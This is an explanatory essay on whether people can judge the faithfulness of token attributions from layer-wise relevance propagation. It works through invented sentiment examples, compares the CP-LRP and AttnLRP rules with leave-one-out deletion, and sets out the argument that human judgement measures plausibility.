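# Whether human evaluation can validate token-level attributions from methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation

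## What token attributions are and what validating one would mean

Token attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution gives each input token a number for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers and auditors use these numbers to find out why a model classified a review as negative or answered a question wrongly. The numbers can misrepresent the model, so they need to be checked. Researchers have often relied on people to check them, but disagree about whether people can.

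A sentiment model sorts reviews into positive and negative. For each label, it computes a raw score, called the logit, and then converts it into a probability. In an example with invented numbers, the logit for "negative" is 0.8 for the sentence "The film was dull". An attribution method divides this logit among the words, giving 0.1 to "The", 0.4 to "film", 0.1 to "was" and 0.2 to "dull". These four scores are the attribution. Printed as colour over the words, they make a heat map, with the strongest colour on "film". *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) has heat maps of this kind, with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, which mark words that count against the label.

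The scores here add up to the logit, as they do in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network's layers by fixed rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying principle that the contributions in each layer sum to the logit. Other methods delete tokens and watch the output, take gradients, or fit a simple model around the input. All of these methods produce a list of real numbers, one per input token, as Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The output can also be something other than a sentiment label. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a variant of LRP to the failures of large language models. It takes the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a better alternative, and divides it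 among the input tokens.

### What would make the ordering right

"Film" scores 0.4 and "dull" scores 0.2. What fact would make that ordering right, and who could know it?

An attribution describes what one particular network did with the sentence. Any reader can tell that "dull" makes the sentence negative, but the network may not have relied on that word. If unhappy reviewers in the training data tended to write "film" and happy ones "movie", the network may well have learned to rely on "film". Adding up the scores can't show which word it used, because swapping the two scores leaves the total at 0.8. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that methods built to satisfy such a sum pass a test of it trivially.

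One candidate is the effect of deleting a token. If deleting "film" lowers the logit from 0.8 to 0.3, and deleting "dull" instead lowers it to 0.5, then the drops of 0.5 and 0.3 are the words' leave-one-out scores. They rank the two words in the same order as the attribution does, but whether they support its sizes depends on the tolerance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, and requires the scores to predict the observed effects of the interventions to within that tolerance. Both words are off by 0.1, so the attribution passes at a tolerance of 0.15 and fails at 0.05. The definition also admits only interventions that training has prepared the model for. This may exclude deleting "film", because sentiment models are not usually trained on inputs like "The was dull".

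Deletion is also only one way to read the scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that an attribution does not itself determine what it claims about the model. It can be read as a forecast of how the output changes when each token changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few important tokens. The last reading is itself ambiguous, because the prediction might depend on the chosen tokens or they might merely suffice for it. In a different model, for example, either "film" or "dull" might be enough to produce the full 0.8. Deleting "film" would then leave the score unchanged because "dull" remains, and so would keeping "film" alone. "Film" would therefore be unimportant in a test of dependence but decisive in a test of sufficiency, and both results would describe the model accurately.

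Shanklin and colleagues conclude that how an explanation will be used has to determine which claim to test. Sarpong and Commey, who are more sceptical, hold that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions one prefers. That seems right for attributions in the abstract, but too strong once someone has specified the claim to test. For example, anyone who can run the model can find out which word's deletion lowers its score more, though a person who has only the heat map cannot. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, say that users in practice normally receive explanations whose correctness they cannot verify.

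### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness, which some authors call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers working on language models often conflate the two, and hold that human judgement can measure only plausibility.

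The film sentence shows how the two can differ. Below are the earlier attribution, an alternative that puts most of the score on "dull", and the leave-one-out scores of the model that relies on "film".

| | The | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution favouring "film" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attribution favouring "dull" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Drop in logit when the token goes | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

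The attribution favouring "film" matches the model's behaviour but looks like a mistake. The one favouring "dull" looks fine to any reader, although it is wrong about this model. A common measure, infidelity, quantifies the difference by averaging the squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Over these four deletions, infidelity is 0.01 for the attribution favouring "film" and 0.055 for the one favouring "dull". If a different model relied on "dull", the attribution favouring "dull" would be the faithful one, but a reader's impression of the two heat maps would stay the same because the heat maps would not have changed.

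An attribution can favour the word readers expect if part of the system was trained to imitate readers. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), describes a hypothetical system in which a selector picks words from a review and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed at its length. The system wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing it with "Hawaii" would flip the label. But the selector was trained to imitate the words that people mark, so it passes on "disappointed", and the user sees that word. LRP has no component trained to imitate readers, so if an LRP heat map is plausible but unfaithful, there must be another cause.

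Readers do confuse the two properties, though. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) discusses heat maps computed for the negative label on negated praise, such as "not good". The negation is red and the sentiment word blue, which the paper says "intuitively makes sense", since the negation makes the phrase negative. That is how English works, and the network may work the same way, but the intuition is not evidence that it does.

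The difference matters legally when people treat an explanation as evidence. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A plausible but unfaithful notice could cite an innocuous factor when the decision was based on a protected characteristic.

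A third property is utility, which is how much an explanation helps people do some task. Jacovi and Goldberg list three things a person might do with highlighted words: dispute a decision, debug the model, or take its advice without knowing the right answer. The attribution favouring "film" is more useful to a developer debugging the model, because it exposes a quirk of the training data. A clerk skimming a thousand reviews for complaints would do better with the rival attribution, which highlights "dull", even though it is wrong about the model. A perfectly faithful attribution that spreads tiny scores over a 600-word review may help neither of them.

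### The forms human evaluation takes

The most direct form is to show people heat maps and ask them to judge what they see. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowd workers saw a film review's label and two copies of the review, each with three sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered "equal". They saw only reviews that both models had classified correctly, so nobody had to judge the explanation of an error. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead asked people to rate how well an explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. People can tell whether highlights support a label by reading them, but ratings of how well an explanation reveals the model's reasons are opinions about its faithfulness.

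A less direct form collects the human judgement in advance. Annotators mark the words they take to be the reason for a label, called a human rationale, and a program later computes how far an attribution's top tokens overlap with the marked words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with such rationales. In the film sentence, an annotator would presumably mark "dull", and the attribution favouring "film" would score zero if only its top token counted. According to *ERASER*, this agreement measures plausibility and does not establish whether the model relied on the marked words.

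In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who has studied several heat maps of the model that relies on "film" might predict "negative" for "The film was a joy", even though the sentence is positive. In counterfactual simulation, a variant used by Hase and Bansal, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for an edited input, such as "The movie was dull". Both tasks score predictions against the model's behaviour, which brings simulation closer to faithfulness than any rating. But simulation still measures a kind of utility, because the result depends on what people manage to do with the explanation.

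People can also use attributions to choose between models. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) compared nine explanation methods, including LRP. They trained two classifiers, one clearly more accurate, and picked texts to which both gave the same label. Participants saw the passages highlighted by each classifier's explanation and said which model was more reasonable. The explanation method scored 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.5 for an unconfident one, −1 or −0.5 for the corresponding wrong answers, and 0 for "no preference". A heat map can score well on this task even if it looks implausible. If the weaker classifier relies on "film", a heat map that shows this will help people reject that classifier, while one that highlights "dull" instead will not. In a second task, participants guessed the model's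 label from the highlighted fragments alone. In a third, they guessed the true class of a text that the model had classified with low confidence, using the evidence for and against the model's label.

Most discussions of these forms use a division from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who sort evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is:

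- Application-grounded evaluation puts experts to work on the real task or part of it, for instance doctors making diagnoses, and compares the machine's explanations with ones that people wrote.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Forward simulation belongs here, and so does a forced choice between two explanations, which the authors call a "basic face-validity test made quantitative".
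- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and lets some formal quantity stand in for the quality of the explanation.

The division does not separate faithfulness from plausibility. Measuring overlap with human rationales is functionally grounded once the rationales have been collected, but the score still depends on human opinion. A perturbation test, which removes or replaces tokens in order of their attribution and measures how the output changes, is also functionally grounded but uses no human judgments. Doshi-Velez and Kim were also concerned with interpretability rather than faithfulness. They define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person in terms the person understands, and people are the obvious judges of that. They therefore recommend formal measures mainly for classes of model that human experiments have already validated. It is much less obvious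 that people should be the final judges of faithfulness.

### Methods and single attributions

Validating LRP means showing that it tends to give faithful attributions for some kind of model and text, whereas validating the four scores for "The film was dull" means showing that those four are right. If LRP orders the words correctly in 95 sentences out of 100, any one heat map is probably correct, but someone looking at it can't tell whether it is among the other five. Jacovi and Goldberg want degrees of faithfulness at both levels, for particular models and tasks and for regions of the input space, down to single inputs.

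Refuting a claim of faithfulness is easier than confirming it. One counterexample refutes the claim that a method is always faithful, while proving that claim, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, would take a very large number of examples or even the entire input space. They expect every method to have counterexamples, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. A better claim to test is that a method is usually faithful enough for debugging on short film reviews, which a single counterexample would not refute. One deletion can be enough to refute a single attribution. If the logit stays at 0.8 without "film", the score of 0.4 was wrong as a prediction of what deletion does. Confirming the whole attribution, even only as a prediction of deletion effects, takes a deletion for every token and an agreed tolerance.

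A person who objects to "film" has not refuted the attribution in this sense. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that when an explanation differs from the words people mark, the explanation method may be poor, but the model may also be inaccurate or reason differently from people. Only a poor method would count against the attribution. In the other two cases, the heat map may look odd and still describe the model accurately.

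## How layer-wise relevance propagation scores one token above another

When an LRP heat map marks "film" more strongly than "dull", the cause may be an odd model or LRP's own arithmetic. Readers need to understand that arithmetic to tell which.

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those the layer below produced, and the last layer produces the logit. LRP goes through the layers in reverse. It first sets the relevance of the output equal to the logit. It then divides that relevance among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this for each unit until it reaches the input. A unit that feeds several others receives a share from each, and LRP adds these shares. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so a token's score is the sum of the relevance those numbers receive.

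Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for networks that classify images. Other researchers have since written rules for applying it to Transformers, the kind of network behind BERT, LLaMA and most other language models. Different rules can give different scores for the same model and text.

### Dividing the score in a linear layer

Under the principle of conservation, the relevances in each layer add up to the logit. This fixes only their total, so LRP also needs a rule for dividing relevance at each kind of operation.

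For linear layers, where each unit adds up weighted inputs, the usual choice is the epsilon rule. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to unit j, which is the input's value times its weight, and zⱼ for the unit's total. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose a single unit has contributions of 3, 1 and −2, so its total is 2. If this unit is the output, its relevance is also 2. With ε close to zero, the inputs receive 3/2, 1/2 and −2/2 of that, which is 3, 1 and −2. The negative score marks an input that pushed the output down. If the unit instead feeds the output through a weight of 5, the logit is 10, the unit's relevance is 10, and the inputs receive 15, 5 and −10.

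The ε term prevents division by nearly zero. Contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9, for example, total only 0.1. If a large weight above gives this unit a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 60, 20 and −78. These scores still add up to 2, but they are large because the contributions almost cancel. Setting ε to 0.1 would halve all three scores but also lose half of the relevance. In practice ε is much smaller and absorbs very little relevance.

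Biases, the constants that units add whatever their input, absorb more relevance. If the unit with contributions 3, 1 and −2 also has a bias of 2, its total and relevance are 4, but the inputs still receive only 3, 1 and −2, and the other 2 goes to the bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that the token scores therefore add up to the logit exactly only if every bias in the model is zero. Bach and colleagues counted biases as extra units, which formally conserves relevance, but a heat map over the text cannot show their share.

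Between linear layers, networks apply functions that take one number and return one number, so LRP passes the relevance through them unchanged.

### Where the scores match deletion

With f(x) for the model's output on the text x, the leave-one-out score of token i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

In the linear unit with contributions 3, 1 and −2, removing the first input lowers the output by 3, from 2 to −1. Removing the second lowers it by 1, and removing the third raises it by 2. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 3, 1 and −2, the same as the LRP scores. The two also match for any number of linear layers without biases, because together the layers still compute a weighted sum of the inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the reason to regard LRP as a substitute for deletion that needs less computation. Leave-one-out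 scores for a 600-token review take 600 extra runs of the model, whereas LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

A single nonlinear step can make LRP scores differ from leave-one-out scores. Suppose a unit adds contributions of 5, 4 and −7, and the network replaces any negative total with zero. The output is 2, and LRP gives the inputs scores of 5, 4 and −7. Removing the first input makes the total −3, and removing the second makes it −2, so the output falls to 0 in both cases. Both inputs therefore have a leave-one-out score of 2, yet LRP ranks the first above the second. Both methods are correct, but LRP divides up the output the network computed, while leave-one-out compares that output with what the network would have computed on a different input.

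### Why attention needs its own rule

Transformers combine information across tokens through attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, from each token's current representation. It compares the query at one position with the keys at every position to get match scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

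A token can affect the outcome through its value, which carries content, or through its key, which determines how much weight it takes from other tokens. The epsilon rule assumes that the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight. In attention, the model computes both factors from the text, and their product does not show how to divide the credit between them. Softmax is also a problem because its outputs are nonzero even when all its inputs are zero. For example, if four tokens all have match scores of zero, each still gets a weight of 0.25.

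*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows where conservation fails if one ignores these problems. It starts with Gradient × Input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the rate at which the logit changes with it, and shows that this amounts to LRP with particular rules. In attention, those rules add or remove relevance whenever the match scores vary together with the tokens, which is likely because the model computes the scores from the tokens. LayerNorm, which divides activations by their standard deviation, loses far more relevance. With a variance of 1 and the usual small constant of one millionth in the divisor, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

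To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of values, so the rule for linear layers applies, and all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. This variant is called CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. On sentiment and handwritten-digit models, the sum of the input scores matched the output much more closely than under Gradient × Input. Ali and colleagues attributed the small remaining gaps to bias terms.

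Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP cannot explain anything that happens in the queries and keys, which are where the model settles how much each token counts. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight. It then passes the weight's half back through softmax with a rule derived from the slope of the function at the current input:

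relevance of match i = match i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of the weights)

Finally, it divides the relevance of each match equally between the query and the key.

An attention step with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the last position in a text attends only to "film" and "dull". Their match scores are 1.39 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each token's value is a single number, 4 for "film" and 15 for "dull". The output, which is also the logit, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2.

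CP-LRP gives "film" a relevance of 3.2 and "dull" 3.0. AttnLRP first splits each amount equally between the word's value and its attention weight, so the values get 1.6 and 1.5, and the weights get the same, for a total of 3.1. The softmax rule then assigns the match for "film" a relevance of 1.39 × (1.6 − 0.8 × 3.1) = −1.22, and the match for "dull" a relevance of 0. Half of the −1.22 goes to the key of "film", which lowers that word's relevance to 0.99, and the other half goes to the query at the last position.

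| | film | dull |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −8.8 | 2.2 |

The two variants rank the words in opposite orders for the same model, text and logit. Deleting "film" shows why AttnLRP gives it a lower score. All the attention would then go to "dull" and the output would rise to 15, so the main effect of "film" is to draw attention away from "dull". CP-LRP cannot capture this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP captures only a little of it, because it uses the slope at the current input and deleting a token is a large change.

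AttnLRP also leaves much of the logit unassigned. The words and the last position together receive 1.88 of the 6.2, and the rest stays in the softmax step. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives a nonzero output for zero inputs, as if it had a bias. In their test on a passage about Mount Everest, two rules that force all the relevance through produced scores as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude and heat maps that looked like random noise, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP scores stayed between −4 and 4.

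The two workable variants also differ on the Everest passage. Achtibat and colleagues asked a model how high climbers got in 1922 and explained one token of its correct answer. AttnLRP gave the matching token in the passage the highest score. CP-LRP assigned much of the relevance to the start-of-text marker and also highlighted words such as "attracts". Most readers would prefer the AttnLRP heat map, but the start marker could have influenced the model's answer. Achtibat and colleagues note that the model attends to many tokens in the passage, so a faithful attribution would highlight more than the answer. Their perturbation tests are better evidence for AttnLRP, which scored 2.50 against 1.72 for CP-LRP on film reviews with LLaMa 2.

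### Measured against deletion in BERT

You et al. compared both variants with leave-one-out scores on BERT, a twelve-layer Transformer, using models trained on two sentiment datasets, SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews). For each text, they hid one token at a time from the attention mechanism, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted label, and correlated these changes with the LRP scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively. If a ranking is good, the output should stay high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and fall quickly when the most relevant are removed first.

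| | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST: CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB: AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB: CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
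| IMDB: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

You et al. report that CP-LRP approximates leave-one-out better, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Their results support this on SST, where CP-LRP has more than twice the correlation with leave-one-out and AttnLRP narrowly leads in the combined removal score, 0.83 to 0.79. That lead comes entirely from removing the most relevant tokens first. On IMDB, however, CP-LRP is ahead in both removal tests, and the correlations with leave-one-out are nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. suggest that tokens in longer texts depend on one another more, which would reduce the gain from CP-LRP.

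The leave-one-out rows give reason not to treat that method as the ground truth for token importance. On both datasets, ranking tokens by their individual deletion effects gives a worse combined removal score than either LRP variant. Removing one token and removing many are different interventions, so a ranking can predict the effect of one well and the other badly. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore counts against LRP only when someone uses its scores to predict the effect of deleting a single token. Hiding tokens may also give BERT inputs unlike its training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

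They also tested which layers cause the mismatch by using CP-LRP in some layers and the AttnLRP rules in the rest. On SST, switching only layers 7 to 12 to CP-LRP raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30. The best mixture of rules therefore differed between the datasets, even though the architecture was the same.

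### The order of multiplication

An attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives the same scores for any two programs that compute the same function, even by different steps. Leave-one-out has this property because it uses only inputs and outputs. LRP depends on the intermediate results, and You and colleagues show with a small example that AttnLRP's equal division of products lacks the property.

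A function that multiplies three numbers outputs 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the relevance to divide is 24. Suppose one network computes this as (2 × 3) × 4. LRP first divides the 24 equally between the intermediate product 2 × 3 and the input 4, giving each 12. It then divides the product's 12 equally between 2 and 3, so the inputs 2, 3 and 4 score 6, 6 and 12. If another network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the input 2 receives 12 and the inputs 3 and 4 share the other 12, so the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

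The networks give the same output for every input, but the 4 appears twice as important as the 2 in the first network and half as important in the second. Leave-one-out gives every factor a score of 24 in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero.

Other rules would divide the 24 differently. The general rule in *AttnLRP* gives each factor in a product of N numbers 1/N of the relevance, so if a network multiplied 2, 3 and 4 in one step, each would receive 8. CP-LRP treats one side of a product as a constant, so the other side receives all the relevance. If 2 × 3 were the attention weight and 4 were the value, the 4 would receive all 24.

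| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4, equal division | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4), equal division | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One three-way product, equal division | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (2 × 3) × 4, with 2 × 3 held constant | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Every LRP row adds up to 24, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The leave-one-out scores add up to 72, so a conserving method cannot match them exactly. At best, it can match their proportions, as the single three-way product does.

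To see whether grouping matters on real data, You and colleagues built two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. They left out softmax, so that the product of queries, keys and values could be computed from either end, and gave both networks the same weights. The networks therefore computed the same function, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks correlated at 0.79, whereas a method with implementation invariance would give a correlation of 1. Neither set of scores correlated much with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical scores for both networks but correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so implementation invariance does not by itself make scores match the effects of deletion.

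In an ordinary Transformer, softmax sits between the two products, so they can't be regrouped as freely. The digit experiment therefore does not show how large the effect is in BERT or LLaMa. But earlier work found similar LRP failures with other components. Researchers solved the problem for one of these, a normalisation step common in image networks, by merging it with the neighbouring layer before running LRP. For attention, You and colleagues propose a similar fix that would treat a whole attention block as a single operation, but they have not built it.

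### The share that belongs to position

A Transformer does not represent word order by default, so its designers add information about position. BERT adds a list of numbers representing each token's position to the list representing the token itself. LLaMa rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP variants for Transformers ignored the relevance that belongs to this positional information.

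For a model that adds position at the input, Bakish and colleagues again use the epsilon rule as their correction. Suppose one number in a token's list is 0.4, with 0.3 from the word and 0.1 from the position, and it receives a relevance of 0.8. The word should get 0.6 and the position 0.2. Counting only the 0.6 loses a quarter of the relevance, and the amount lost differs between tokens. In three sizes of an image model, Bakish and colleagues found that position accounted for 9% to 22% of the total relevance. For models like LLaMa, they collect the relevance of the rotations in every layer and add it to the token's score. CP-LRP cannot do this because it passes no relevance through the queries and keys.

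They also construct an extreme case, a tiny network whose output depends only on the distance between two tokens. The earlier rules assign zero relevance to both tokens.

On a LLaMa 2 model trained to classify film reviews, the corrected scores did better than AttnLRP in perturbation tests. The improvement is hard to attribute to position alone, because the method also changes how scores are added up, summing only positive relevance, separately for each layer. When Bakish and colleagues removed this change but kept the positional share, the results were worse than AttnLRP's on three of four measures.

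Discarding negative relevance can reverse the ranking of two tokens. If "film" receives relevances of 5 and −4 and "dull" receives 2, "dull" has the higher total, 2 to 1, but "film" ranks higher, 5 to 2, once the negative part is discarded.

### Reading a gap between two tokens

When "film" is darker than "dull" in a heat map, the model may have relied on "film" more, or the difference may depend on how relevance was calculated. It might disappear or reverse under another rule for attention, another grouping of the same multiplications, or another way of adding up positive and negative parts. The colours do not show which explanation is right, and the label "LRP" does not specify which rules were used. According to *A Close Look*, early implementations for Transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of every layer.

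Researchers also cannot recommend one rule for every model. On a benchmark of subject-verb agreement, *A Close Look* found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. The three models have largely similar components, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The look of the heat maps has also influenced which rule researchers use. The gamma rule, a variant of the epsilon rule, gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total. In its most extreme form, it ignores contributions with the opposite sign, so the unit with contributions 3, 1 and −2 would give its inputs 1.5, 0.5 and 0. On an image model, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the perturbation score of CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP then raised it only to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues did not use the gamma rule on language models because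 the heat maps there had no visible noise, but a clean heat map can still put two tokens in the wrong order.

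## The argument that people cannot judge whether an attribution is faithful

A reader who sees "film" marked more strongly than "dull" will probably think that the heat map is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that such reactions have no place in a test of faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. Their argument takes up only a few lines, but researchers still rely on it. It can be set out in steps:

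1. To judge whether an attribution is faithful, a person has to know how the model reached its output.
2. Someone who knew that would not need the attribution.
3. The people whom researchers ask to judge attributions do need them.
4. So these people do not know how the model reached its output, and cannot judge whether the attribution is faithful.
5. Their judgements therefore measure plausibility.

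Jacovi and Goldberg do not state the third step. They add that, for similar reasons, researchers cannot collect correct answers to test attributions against. Annotators who can say whether a review is positive still cannot say whether 0.4 is the right score for "film".

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) is a forerunner of the argument. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Herman warns that when users understand the task poorly, explanations can score better in human evaluation by matching that poor understanding, even as they become less faithful. Researchers then copy the methods that scored well, so the bias can build up without anyone intending it.

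### Ranking one token above another

Jacovi and Goldberg write about explanations as a whole, but their argument is stronger when applied to why one token scores above another, because judging that takes more detailed knowledge. Someone who has read the training data may know that unhappy reviewers tended to write "film" and rightly suspect that the model relies on the word. But whether "film" counted for more than "dull" in this sentence depends on the sizes of two effects in one run of the network.

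LRP's ranking of tokens also depends on which propagation rules are used. In the invented attention step, CP-LRP ranked "film" first and AttnLRP ranked "dull" first. A reader who expects "dull" to come first would approve of the AttnLRP heat map regardless of what the network had computed.

For most pairs of tokens, readers have no expectation about which weighed more. A sentence of 20 tokens contains 190 pairs, and a review of 600 tokens contains 179,700. People expect "dull" to weigh more than "the", but they have hardly any view about "was" and "the", or about two different complaints.

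Highlights can also look reasonable when they had no part in the decision, as in the system that relied on "Iran" but showed the user "disappointed". *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hypothetical system, which decides on a label from the whole review, picks the three most positive or most negative words to match that label, and then classifies the review from those words alone. Studying the three words would not reveal what had determined the label.

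### Gold labels and user performance

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to gold labels, the answers or annotations people supply as correct. They object that an explanation method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. Suppose the model that relies on "film" labels "The film was a joy" negative. An annotator explaining the correct label would mark "joy", while a faithful attribution for "negative" would favour "film" and so fail the comparison. Annotators could not mark a reason for "negative" either, because the sentence contains none. Dropping such errors from the test would exclude the cases that developers often most want explained.

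Gold labels are a problem even when the model is right, because annotators mark what the model should have used. The comparison therefore favours attributions that resemble the annotators' own reasons. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey that endorses these guidelines, Lyu et al. (2024) describe an extreme case in which someone asks users which features they would rely on and then presents the answers as the explanation of the model. Users would find this explanation perfectly plausible, although producing it would not require running the model.

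The second extension concerns user performance, since researchers often test explanations by measuring how well people do a task with a model's help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model assigns one of two labels to each of 100 reviews and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every label also gets 80 right, while one who reverses the label whenever punctuation is highlighted gets all 100 right, even though the heat maps contain no information about what any token contributed.

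Nobody could build exactly this system without already knowing which outputs were wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will help users. Such a correlation could arise by accident, for instance if a method gave tidier heat maps for easy reviews. The example proves that good user performance does not establish faithfulness, but not their stronger claim that performance is "unrelated to faithfulness". A faithful attribution may well help more than a plausible one when the task is to predict outputs that people would not expect.

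Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood but the explanation cites earlier convictions, the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation, whereas an odd one might have raised suspicion.

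*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) points out that people can recognise intuitively that a model should not use race to predict reoffending, or the word "Chicago" to detect deceptive reviews. It treats this as a way for explanations to help people spot likely errors. People could use such knowledge to criticise the model, but only if the explanation shows what the model used.

### How much a convincing heat map is worth

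Even if human judgement measures only plausibility, plausibility might be evidence of faithfulness. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

P(faithful | convincing) = P(convincing | faithful) × P(faithful) / P(convincing)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that readers see 200 heat maps, of which 100 are faithful and 100 are unfaithful. They find 70 of the faithful ones and 60 of the unfaithful ones convincing. The chance that a convincing heat map is faithful is then 70/130, or 54%, barely higher than the 50% chance for a heat map picked at random.

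Now suppose the model uses a shortcut, such as the word "film". Faithful heat maps then look strange, and readers find only 20 out of 100 convincing. If they still find 60 out of 100 unfaithful ones convincing, only 20 of the 80 convincing heat maps, or 25%, are faithful. An auditor would then do better to trust the unconvincing ones.

Auditors usually do not know whether a model uses a shortcut. If they put the chance at 20%, they should expect 60% of faithful heat maps to convince readers (0.8 × 70% without a shortcut + 0.2 × 20% with one). Unfaithful heat maps convince readers at the same rate, so the readers' verdict does not help auditors tell the two apart.

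| | Faithful maps that convince | Unfaithful maps that convince | Chance that a convincing map is faithful | Chance that an unconvincing map is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Shortcut | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| 20% chance of a shortcut | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

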